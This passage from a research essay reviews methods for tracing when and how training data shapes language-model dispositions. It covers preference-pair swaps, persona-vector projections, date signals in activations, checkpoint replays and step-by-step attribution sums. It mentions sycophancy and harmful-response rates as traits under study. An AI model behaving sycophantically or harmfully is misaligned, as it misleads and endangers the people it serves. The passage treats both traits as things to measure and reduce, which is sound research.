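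Swapping 30,000 random pairs as a control lowered the harmful rate to 5.0%, so the choice of pairs can explain only part of the fall to 1.7%. The error margins account for the choice of test prompts but not for differences between training runs, which probably explain why removing random pairs gave rates from 6.7% to 8.2%.

Xiao and Aranguri's retraining is much stronger evidence of cause than a high projection alone. But the fault they studied is narrower than a general disposition, and mislabelled preference pairs are a more direct cause than scattered web text. The method also scores every pair using the model from before preference optimisation, so the scores don't show when during that stage a pair had its effect.

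*Persona Vectors* (2025), by Runjin Chen and co-workers, introduced the underlying technique, which projects fine-tuning data for chat models onto directions for traits such as malice and sycophancy. According to Xiao and Aranguri, these projections correlated strongly with how the models' traits changed during fine-tuning. This supports using projections to screen a dataset before training. Yang and colleagues used them to screen for sycophancy after the fact. Chen's results, like Xiao and Aranguri's, concern post-training data, where every example has a response that the model learns to give or avoid. Nobody knows how well they carry over to pretraining, where most documents have no such response.

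Projections can also be poor guides to behaviour. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tested a sycophancy direction of this kind on answers to people seeking advice. The direction barely distinguished answers in which pushback was central from answers with no pushback, with an AUROC of 0.57 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

For pretraining, a researcher could average the projections of the sequences in each batch, then replay the batches with the highest and lowest averages. The replay would show whether a high projection comes with a real effect on the trait score, which the projection alone can't establish.

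### Reading dates from activations

If researchers could tell from a model's activations when it learned something, they might not need to replay anything. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found that activations do contain this information in one setting. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B in six successive stages on questions and answers about different famous people, whose names they had replaced with random strings. They then asked the final model new questions about these people and averaged its activations separately for the people from each stage. The six averages lay in training order along one direction in activation space.

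A simple classifier distinguished people in the first stage from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for people it hadn't been trained on. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated one stage's data at the end, that stage's average moved to the most recent position, so the direction mostly reflected the latest exposure. More training on a stage also made it look more recent. After 30 further passes over all the data mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, against 50% by chance.

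This works because each name belongs to one known stage. A disposition has no such label, and the text that shapes it appears throughout training. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues mixed all six datasets from the start, the classifier did no better than chance. An ordinary shuffled pretraining run is much closer to that case. The classifier method might help show whether a model was trained on text about a particular named character before or after mid-training, but not when the model became sycophantic.

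### Local effects and the finished model

Unlike the other methods, a well-controlled replay provides direct evidence that certain text changed a disposition at a known moment. Repeating the replay from many checkpoints could show when the model is most responsive to that kind of text. A replay alone can't show how much of the change will remain at the end of training.

A researcher could try to account for the finished model by adding up the changes at every step:

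S(end) − S(start) = Σ [S(after step t) − S(before step t)]

The changes in a behaviour score from batch to batch always add up to the total change, because the intermediate scores cancel. Ding and colleagues use the same kind of sum for prediction error and divide each step's change among the examples in its batch. With their approximation, training runs at about 95% of its normal speed, so a researcher could compute such estimates while rerunning part of training.

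However, a document's share of this sum does not measure the effect of removing it. In the earlier dilution example, the first relevant document would get about 150 times as much credit as the 5,000th, although removing either has the same negligible effect on the final score.

Later training can also amplify an effect that does not show up in any trait score at the time. In the refusal experiment by Lu and colleagues, the benefit of the safety text appeared only during preference optimisation, so a researcher who replayed training and measured refusals just after that text might have found no effect. To detect it, the researcher would have to put both branches through the same later training before comparing them.
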